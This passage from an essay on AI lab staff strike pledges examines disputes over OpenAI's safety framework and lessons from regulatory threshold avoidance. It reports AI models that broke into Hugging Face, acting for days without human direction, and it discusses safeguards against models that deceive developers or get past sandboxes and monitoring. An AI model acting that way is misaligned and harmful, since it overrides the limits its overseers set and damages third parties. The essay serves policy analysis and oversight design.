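### "In conjunction with"

The Pentagon disputes were about limits on a customer, but OpenAI has also had two disputes over its own safety framework. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. For each level, a table describes the risk in one column and lists the safeguards in another.

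GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026, was the first to reach High for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires protection for "large-scale internal deployment" against a misaligned model, meaning one that deceives its developers, sabotages their work or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without that protection.

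OpenAI replied that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the protection. It said the requirement applied only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The model had not shown this ability in tests, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. The company conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*) and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report it published with the model.

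The phrase appears in the framework's column on risks, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that keep it under control. The safeguards column has no such condition. OpenAI's best argument is that the column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so a safeguard need not apply where the risk it addresses is absent. That reading is possible, but someone using the table as a checklist would have expected the safeguard to apply. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

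Even under OpenAI's interpretation, someone had to decide whether the model was autonomous. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks unaided.

Since January, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks. A breach could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

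If OpenAI's staff had pledged to strike over any model released without a safeguard that the company's framework required, several hundred people would have had to decide whether a phrase in one column of a table governed a bullet point in the next. Those who wanted to keep working could have cited the Safety Advisory Group. Signers could avoid this particular problem by copying the safeguards they care about into the pledge, without cross-references.

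### "All severity levels"

By July the argument about autonomy was hard to sustain, because the models that broke into Hugging Face had worked for days without human direction. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project asked where the safeguards were now. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that critics also thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified strong enough safeguards.

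A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Johnston thought that on a plain reading the models qualified, but he accepted that "all severity levels" was open to dispute. It could mean that a model must be able to exploit even the most serious flaws, such as those that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. The flaws in the July break-in may not have been that severe. This doubt affects only the first route, but the words "novel" and "hardened" in the second are just as open to argument. Critics could say that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face and that they had worked out how themselves. Someone defending a lower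 rating could answer that logging in with passwords left on the public internet is hardly a new kind of attack.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It promised a review under the framework, and on 28 July it said it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. These steps were a partial halt for that one model, but OpenAI did not concede that the framework required one.

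Over the next few weeks, OpenAI reached the Critical level with Astra, a model that was not involved in the break-in. The company described what it was doing in four posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reported |
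|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and was pausing Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarted the large run |
| 1 September | It rated Astra Critical, the first model it had placed at that level |
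| 3 September | It released GPT-6 Astra |

In the 7 August post, OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident, at its existing rating of High. None of the four posts gives a rating for the research prototype, which had done most of the damage. OpenAI called Astra the first model at Critical, so it had evidently not rated the prototype Critical. So the critics got a pause and a Critical rating, but OpenAI never accepted their claim about July. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

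Whether OpenAI did what its framework required depends on what "halt" means. OpenAI stopped some of Astra's development and continued the rest under tighter controls. Read strictly, a halt means stopping everything. OpenAI could reply that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards, so work that met the new controls was allowed. It also began restricting Astra more than three weeks before it was sure of the rating, which is more cautious than waiting for proof. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, and said the security work had delayed frontier research.

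A pledge to strike "if the company keeps developing a Critical model" would have split its signers at least twice that summer, first over the prototype's rating and then over whether a partial pause was enough. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Signers could have guarded against a weaker version by writing the old one into their pledge, but that would also have kept the old version's "all severity levels".

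### What this suggests about q

In the earlier decision model, q is the chance that staff walk out over a detour. With the figures used there, the detour stops being worthwhile for the lab once q exceeds about 0.27. None of the four disputes led to a known collective stoppage, which suggests that q is lower than that.

Four disputes without a walkout are weaker evidence than they look. If q were 0.27 and the disputes were independent, the chance of seeing no walkout in any of them would be 0.73^4, or about 28%. That chance would fall below 5% only with ten such disputes. The evidence is weaker still because three of the four disputes were at OpenAI, so they were not independent.

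Nobody in these disputes had promised to stop work, so a Google employee who signed the April letter and kept working broke no promise. People who had publicly pledged to strike, and knew that hundreds of colleagues had too, would probably be more willing to do so, though how much more is a guess. Also, most of the people quoted in the two disputes over OpenAI's framework were outsiders, and little is known about what the staff thought.

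The disputes do suggest how a pledge could fail even if most signers thought the company had crossed the line. Suppose 300 people have signed, a walkout needs 200 of them to do real damage, and people will strike only if they expect at least 200 to join. If the company openly crosses the line, 270 agree that the pledge applies, and they walk out. If the company works around the line instead, 180 think the pledge applies and 120 accept the company's explanation, so nobody strikes. The company can prevent the walkout by persuading 101 signers, and many of them would like to be persuaded.

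A lab can also lower q by giving the protesters part of what they want, as OpenAI's amendment in March suggests. If q is 0.3 and the model's other figures are unchanged, the detour is worth −10 and the lab would refrain. If a concession takes 10 off the detour's value but satisfies enough people to bring q down to 0.1, the detour is worth 40 and the lab goes ahead. A concession need not be cynical, because it can fix the problem, and the clause on purchased data fixed some of it. But signers can expect an offer of better wording soon after they object, and it would help to decide beforehand what wording they would accept.

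It would also help to decide who settles an argument. OpenAI's new monitoring system has a useful rule for this. When it raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. The burden is on whoever wants to continue. A pledge could work the same way, more slowly:

> If signers disagree about whether the company has crossed the line, a panel of nine that we elected in advance decides within ten days. If it has not decided by then, we stop work.

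With a panel, each signer no longer has to guess how 299 others read a phrase. The deadline gives the company a reason to hand over documents, since silence would lead to a strike. The panel might still get it wrong, and management would know whom to pressure. Electing a few outsiders, such as a retired judge or a contract lawyer, would make that pressure less effective, but the company might refuse to show them anything confidential.

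In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, ten days would probably have been enough for the panel, because the framework was public and the argument was about how to read it. In the Pentagon dispute, OpenAI changed the contract on the third day, so the panel would have had to judge the new wording without seeing the rest of the contract. The July break-in would have been the hardest case. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, but it gave no rating for the prototype when it disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. A panel waiting for that rating would have reached its deadline on 31 July, and the signers would have had to strike just as OpenAI was pausing some of the same work.

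## What regulatory thresholds show about avoidance and its remedies

Too few employee pledges exist for anyone to measure how often companies work around them. But governments have applied numerical thresholds to companies for decades. Economists have tried to count the companies that stay just under these thresholds, and lawmakers have tried several ways of catching those that do so deliberately.

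### Counting the firms below a threshold

Bunching is economists' term for an unusually large number of firms just on the favourable side of a threshold. To estimate it, they count the firms of each size, set aside the sizes near the threshold, and fit a smooth curve to the rest. They use the curve to predict how many firms would be near the threshold without the rule, and the estimate is the difference between the real count and that prediction.

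French firms take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees. For years these included setting up a works council, an elected staff body with its own budget, and sharing some profits with employees. *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025) reports that 1,213 firms declared 49 employees in their tax returns for 2018, and only 537 declared 50. As a made-up example, if the smooth curve predicted 800 firms at 49 and 780 at 50, there would be 413 more firms than predicted at 49 and 243 fewer at 50. The two differences need not match, because some of the extra firms at 49 might otherwise have had 51 employees, or 60.

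The method works only if the curve is right and firms report their true sizes. In France, the second assumption was badly wrong.

### Forty-nine employees on paper

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) gives the best-known estimate of what the French rules cost. It uses tax records from 1995 to 2007 and focuses on manufacturing. In many countries, the number of firms falls steadily with size, forming a roughly straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. In France, the line bulged just below 50 employees, dipped just above, and then continued at a lower level.

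The lower level matters most for Garicano and colleagues' estimate. A one-off cost at 50 employees would produce only a bulge and a dip, whereas a cost that rises with every worker makes all the larger firms hire less, which moves the whole upper part of the line down. They calculated from the size of that drop that the rules cost larger firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if French wages could fall freely to absorb the cost.

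They thought false headcounts were unlikely to matter much, because employers faced heavy fines, the state had 2,190 inspectors, and a worker is harder to hide than revenue. Firms just below the threshold also invested more per worker, and their employees' annual hours rose from about 1,650 to 1,710, as one would expect if the firms wanted more output without hiring.

*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) tested this with payroll records. Employers file these for social security, listing each employee's dates and hours, and can be fined for errors. When the economists recalculated every firm's headcount from these records, using the tax form's definition, the spike at 49 disappeared.

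They then compared the two figures firm by firm. About 50% of firms well below the threshold reported fewer employees than the payroll records showed, which could be carelessness. Among firms with around 50 employees, the share rose to about 70%. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, so that they reported 49, a pattern carelessness would not produce.

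Firms risked little by declaring a false headcount. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) explain in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* that the tax authorities did not use the headcount to calculate corporate tax, so they had no reason to check it. The law on works councils used a different count, based on full-time equivalents, which unions and employees could not calculate, but they could look up the declared figure online. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50, but did not jump when the real headcount reached 50.

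So the spike at 49 comes almost entirely from reporting. The amount of real shrinkage is less clear. Mikayelyan and colleagues found no spike in payroll data up to 2022 either, but did find a broad, low bump. On average there were about 4,370 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than the straight line predicts. If all of them had grown past the threshold, France would have had 13% more firms with at least 50 employees in 2022. The analysts call the effect modest and warn that something other than the threshold might explain it.

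Garicano and colleagues' estimate holds up even though the spike does not. They got similar results from payroll data because they relied mainly on how much lower the line is above 50. But their model assumes that firms above the threshold obey the rules, and many did not. Among firms that really had around 70 employees, more than half had not reported a works council election. Askenazy and colleagues also found that firms declaring 49 employees grew no more slowly than those declaring 50 or more, which weakens the case that the threshold holds them back a great deal.

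People who had signed a pledge with a compute line would care whether a lab shrank its model or misreported its compute. A lab that trains a model with 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP has at least kept it smaller than it might have been, while a lab that uses twice as much compute and publishes the same figure has given the signers nothing. The two cases look identical from outside the lab. Signers also couldn't use bunching to tell that something was wrong, because the method needs hundreds of firms and only a few labs train models on this scale, so three models just under the line could be a coincidence.

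### The firms that never get near the line

Bunching can also understate a threshold's effect. From 1973 to 2009, Finnish firms that wrote off more than €50,500 a year for wear on their buildings and equipment paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than other firms. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, estimate that the higher rate reduced the number of firms above the threshold by 18%. The shortage extended to firms with write-offs more than eight times the threshold, far outside the range that bunching studies normally examine.

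A firm that holds back its growth this year starts next year smaller. Jysmä and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simplified economy in which firms are either small or large. Suppose that each year 10% of small firms become large and 10% of large firms become small. Over time, the split settles at half small and half large. If a threshold deters 30% of the firms that would have grown, only 7% of small firms become large each year, and the share of large firms settles at 0.07/(0.07 + 0.10), or 41%. That is about 18% fewer large firms, even though firms would not visibly cluster just below the threshold.

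These percentages are invented, but the Finnish researchers tested the mechanism well. They predicted how firms would be distributed without the tax threshold, using data from before it was abolished, and the later distribution was close to the prediction.

A finance ministry would count the missing firms as a loss, but signers of a pledge might count a missing model as a success, since a lab that put off a 3 × 10^27 run because of the pledge would have done what they wanted. The postponed model would not appear among the models just below the line, so a list of near misses would make the pledge look less effective than it was. The comparison with Finland is loose because firms usually grow gradually, while a lab chooses the size of its next model in one decision.

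### Splitting cash deposits

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer can try to avoid a report by splitting the cash into smaller transactions, but US law makes this a crime called structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to people who act "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. Two shopkeepers could therefore make identical deposits of $9,000, and only the one trying to avoid a report would have committed a crime.

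How hard it is to prove purpose depends on how lawmakers write the test. In 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno. To pay it, he bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each from different banks. He plainly knew that banks had to report larger cash transactions and wanted to avoid those reports, but he said he had not known that avoiding them was illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that defence in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), because the law then punished only people who broke it "willfully".

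The government would now have to prove that each defendant knew structuring was illegal, as well as knowing about the bank's duty to report. The Department of Justice's *Structuring* describes convicted defendants flooding the courts with petitions. Congress removed the word that September, and prosecutors no longer had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the penalty as up to five years in prison, or up to ten in aggravated cases.

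The easier test caught people few would call criminals. A restaurant that banks its takings every few days may rarely deposit more than $10,000, and some owners had heard that large deposits meant extra paperwork. The Internal Revenue Service seized money from small businesses over such patterns even when the owners had earned the money legally. The agency said in 2014 that it would mostly stop, and in 2019 Congress restricted these seizures to money that came from an illegal source or was deposited this way to hide another crime.

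Nobody knows how well the law against splitting deposits prevents the practice, because a deposit below the reporting threshold produces no report unless a bank finds it suspicious. People who split deposits without raising suspicion therefore don't appear in the records.

### Chips made to fit an export limit

In October 2022 the United States restricted the export to China of chips that reached two thresholds at once, one for computing speed and one for how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. The second threshold was 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the rate of Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training AI models. Nvidia began selling China the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later did much the same with its newer H100 and called the result the H800.

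Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's clear test for reduced export control and that customers could not program it to exceed the limit. Both statements were true. The government had published a specification, and within weeks the company had openly built a product to meet it.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on data exchange and relied on a chip's total processing performance instead. It also limited performance per unit of chip area, so that manufacturers could not avoid the rule by selling many small chips in place of a large one. Nvidia then needed a licence to send the A800 and H800 to China. But the chips already delivered stayed there, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

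After the revision, Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. The government required a licence for the H20 too in April 2025, then said a few months later that it would grant licences. Each time, officials had to work out which feature of a chip mattered and remain willing to restrict it.

### Vans with temporary seats

The United States charges a 25% duty on imported cargo vans and 2.5% on passenger vehicles. Between 2009 and 2013, Ford imported Transit Connect vans from Turkey with rear seats and paid the lower rate. After customs clearance, contractors removed the rear seats from many of the vans, and Ford sold them as cargo vans. On a van worth $20,000, the difference in duty would be $4,500, far more than a cheap bench seat costs.

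Ford argued that customs law classifies goods in the condition in which they arrive, and that importers may design a product to qualify for a lower rate. The argument is respectable, because courts have long allowed such designs when the product is genuine. Customs officials ruled against Ford in 2013. The Court of International Trade sided with the company in 2017, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2019. Because the lower rate covers vehicles principally designed to carry people, the appeals court held that judges could consider the vans' intended use, including what Ford did to them after they arrived. In March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims, without a finding of liability.

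The court asked what the vans were for, so it did not have to decide whether Ford had a bad motive. The seats were removed within days of the vans' arrival, which was strong evidence that the vans were for carrying cargo. A test of function like this suits a product whose description on paper differs from its actual use. But the settlement came 15 years after the first imports, long after Ford had sold the vans.

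### Layoffs in instalments

The US WARN Act of 1988 requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. For most sites, a mass layoff means laying off at least 50 people who make up at least a third of the workforce. An employer with 120 people at a site could try to avoid giving notice by dismissing 30 in January and 30 in March.

The act adds such groups together if the dismissals fall within 90 days, unless the employer shows that they had separate causes and were not an attempt to evade the law. In this example the employer would owe notice to all 60. If it had lost a customer in January and had a fire in March, it could cite those as separate causes. The employer, which has the relevant records, must explain the timing, and the worker does not have to prove a scheme.

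An employer can still wait until May to lay off the second group, when the 90 days have passed and the two layoffs count as separate. But it must then pay 30 people for another two months, roughly as long as a notice period would have given them. Waiting therefore costs about as much as complying, so the rule can work even when an employer knows exactly where the boundary is.

### Whether the remedies reduce avoidance

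None of these four cases includes measurements of avoidance both before and after a remedy. Evidence from France comes closer, although the results are mixed.

French courts and company agreements can treat several affiliated firms as a single unit and add up their staff. Otherwise, an employer with 90 people could stay below the 50-employee threshold by setting up two companies of 45. Mikayelyan and colleagues checked whether independent firms were more likely to become part of a group as they approached 50 employees, and found no sign that they were. They think the legal limits on splitting may be one explanation. But Garicano and colleagues found that the break at 50 became less pronounced when they added subsidiaries together, which could mean that some employers had divided their firms. Neither result shows what employers would do without the aggregation rule.

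France also made its threshold less abrupt. Under a 2019 law, most of the affected duties begin only after a firm has been at or above the threshold for five consecutive years. In tax returns, the number of firms reporting 50 or 51 employees rose from 38% of the number reporting 48 or 49 in 2017 to 52% in 2022. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest that the grace period made employers less anxious, and that false headcounts became harder to justify once the agency that collects social security contributions began sending each firm an official one in 2018. They did not test either idea. The bump in the payroll data, the part that may be real, did not shrink.

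If the second explanation is right, an independent count may reduce avoidance as much as a new rule would. A pledge's signers could similarly ask for an outside assessor to confirm each model's training compute.

### Writing the remedies into a pledge

Employees could copy some version of all four remedies.

| Remedy | Legal example | What signers could write | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
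| Aggregation | Layoffs within 90 days | "Models sold as one product count as one model" | The company sells them separately |
| Test of purpose | Structuring | "A release counts if the company chose its form mainly to avoid this pledge" | The company had another believable reason |
| Test of function | Ford's vans | "A preview that people use for their ordinary work is a deployment" | Signers disagree about what ordinary work is |
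| Quick revision | The 2023 chip rules | "An elected panel may change the definitions" | Signers do not accept the change |

Aggregation is the easiest to use, because signers need records and not a theory of what management was thinking. The laws on training compute already add up the stages of a single model, but they would not obviously cover two models in one product. Suppose a lab trains a coding model and a science model from scratch with 6 × 10^26 FLOP each, then sells a service that sends each question to whichever is better at it. Customers get the benefit of 1.2 × 10^27 operations, and neither model crosses the line. Signers could adapt the layoff rule:

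> If the company releases several models within 12 months, we add up their training compute, unless the company shows that they are separate products with separate purposes.

This would sometimes count too much. Two models of that size are probably less capable, and less dangerous, than one model trained with the combined total. The lab might also have good reasons to release a chatbot and a video generator in the same year. The second half of the clause lets the lab show those reasons, which it could do easily.

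A function test would be most useful for previews. The 200-person limit proposed earlier already applies regardless of labels, but it counts a user who tries the model once the same as one who relies on it every day. Asking whether people use the model for ordinary work gets closer to what deployment means. This test is less precise, so it would probably work best for settling doubtful cases below the limit, such as a bank with 150 engineers who have used an "evaluation" copy for a year.

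Quick revision is difficult because hundreds of people have made the promise and nobody can change it for them. They could agree to a procedure when they sign:

> The panel may change a definition to close a workaround. The change takes effect after 14 days, and any signer who objects may withdraw before then.

A pledge with this clause could respond in two weeks, while the US government took a year to revise its chip rules. The panel could still be too late for a release that happens in a day. Each revision would also give reluctant signers an honourable reason to withdraw, which management would welcome. The panel should probably revise the pledge only for workarounds that could be used again.

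### What signers lack and what they know

A government can demand documents, fine a company and go to court. Ford could put off paying for years, but the government could still collect. Employees' only sanction is to stop work, which costs them their wages and loses much of its force once the company releases the model, so they cannot use it in 2041 over something the company did in 2026.

The signers do have the advantage of working inside the company. If a manager tells an engineer to stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^26 because of the pledge, the engineer knows the reason firsthand. The signers can then refuse to do more work without having to persuade a judge, follow the rules of evidence, or prove a motive beyond reasonable doubt.

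The French evidence is a reason not to rely too much on this, because French employees worked inside their companies too. Staff representatives could see the register of employees but not the hours of part-time workers, which they needed for the legal count. Only an auditor appointed by the works council had a right to see everything, so employees already needed a works council to prove that their firm was large enough to require one.

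In one case that Askenazy and colleagues describe, a firm paid no profit share for 2005, saying it had fewer than 50 employees. It later grew and set up a works council, whose auditor went back over the records. The auditor counted 50.31 employees for November 2004, and the company's expert counted 49.98. France's highest civil court ruled for the workers in June 2017. Labour inspectors could have requested the records at any time, but neither the workers nor the three lower courts ever asked them to.

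Staff at a lab could be in the same position with a model's total training compute. They would need a right to the figures before a dispute begins, or an assessor who already has them. The power to inspect does little if nobody uses it, so the pledge should also specify who checks and when.

### When a purpose test leaves people unsure

A broad purpose test covers workarounds that nobody thought of when they wrote the pledge, but people who have promised to give up their pay should be able to tell when they must do it. They can look up whether a model used more than 10^27 FLOP, but not whether the company chose a partner "mainly" to avoid a strike. Management would also be unsure which previews and partnerships are safe, so it may drop useful ones or decide that the signers will accuse it whatever it does.

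If most unusual releases are innocent, even a fairly accurate panel would call many strikes by mistake. Suppose a lab makes 20 limited or partner releases over three years, and two of them are deliberate attempts to avoid the pledge. A panel that judges 90% of cases correctly would on average catch 1.8 of the two and wrongly condemn 1.8 of the other 18, so half of its strikes would be against innocent releases. If the panel required stronger evidence, it might catch only 60% of the real attempts but condemn just 2% of the innocent releases. It would then call about 1.6 strikes, roughly three-quarters of them justified.

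Tax authorities have the same problem with general anti-avoidance rules, which let them disregard an artificial arrangement even if it satisfies every specific provision. Britain's rule, passed in 2013, sets a deliberately high bar. It applies only if the taxpayer's main purpose was to save tax and nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. Before using the rule, the tax authority must put the case to an independent advisory panel, but it does not have to follow the panel's opinion. It is hard to say how much avoidance the rule prevents, because an adviser who drops a scheme at the planning stage has no reason to report it.

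Signers could borrow both the high bar and the panel:

> If at least seven of the nine panel members find that the company's only believable reason for the form of a release was to avoid this pledge, the company has 14 days to publish the assessment. If it does not, we stop work.

The panel suggested earlier for disputes over wording would call a strike if it had not decided within ten days. Here there should be no strike unless seven members agree, because the company has followed the red line's wording and the signers are asking for more than that wording required. The 14 days also make a mistake less harmful, since a company the panel wrongly accuses can publish an assessment, at some expense, and nobody loses any pay.

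The purpose test would miss many workarounds. Like the securities rule on funds set up to hide the number of shareholders, it would not cover a partner with a real business of its own, and a company with competent lawyers will usually have documented some other reason. Signers would be unwise to rely on it for workarounds they can foresee. Previews, partner releases and split training runs are predictable enough to have their own clauses, which leaves the purpose test for unforeseen arrangements that have no other plausible explanation.
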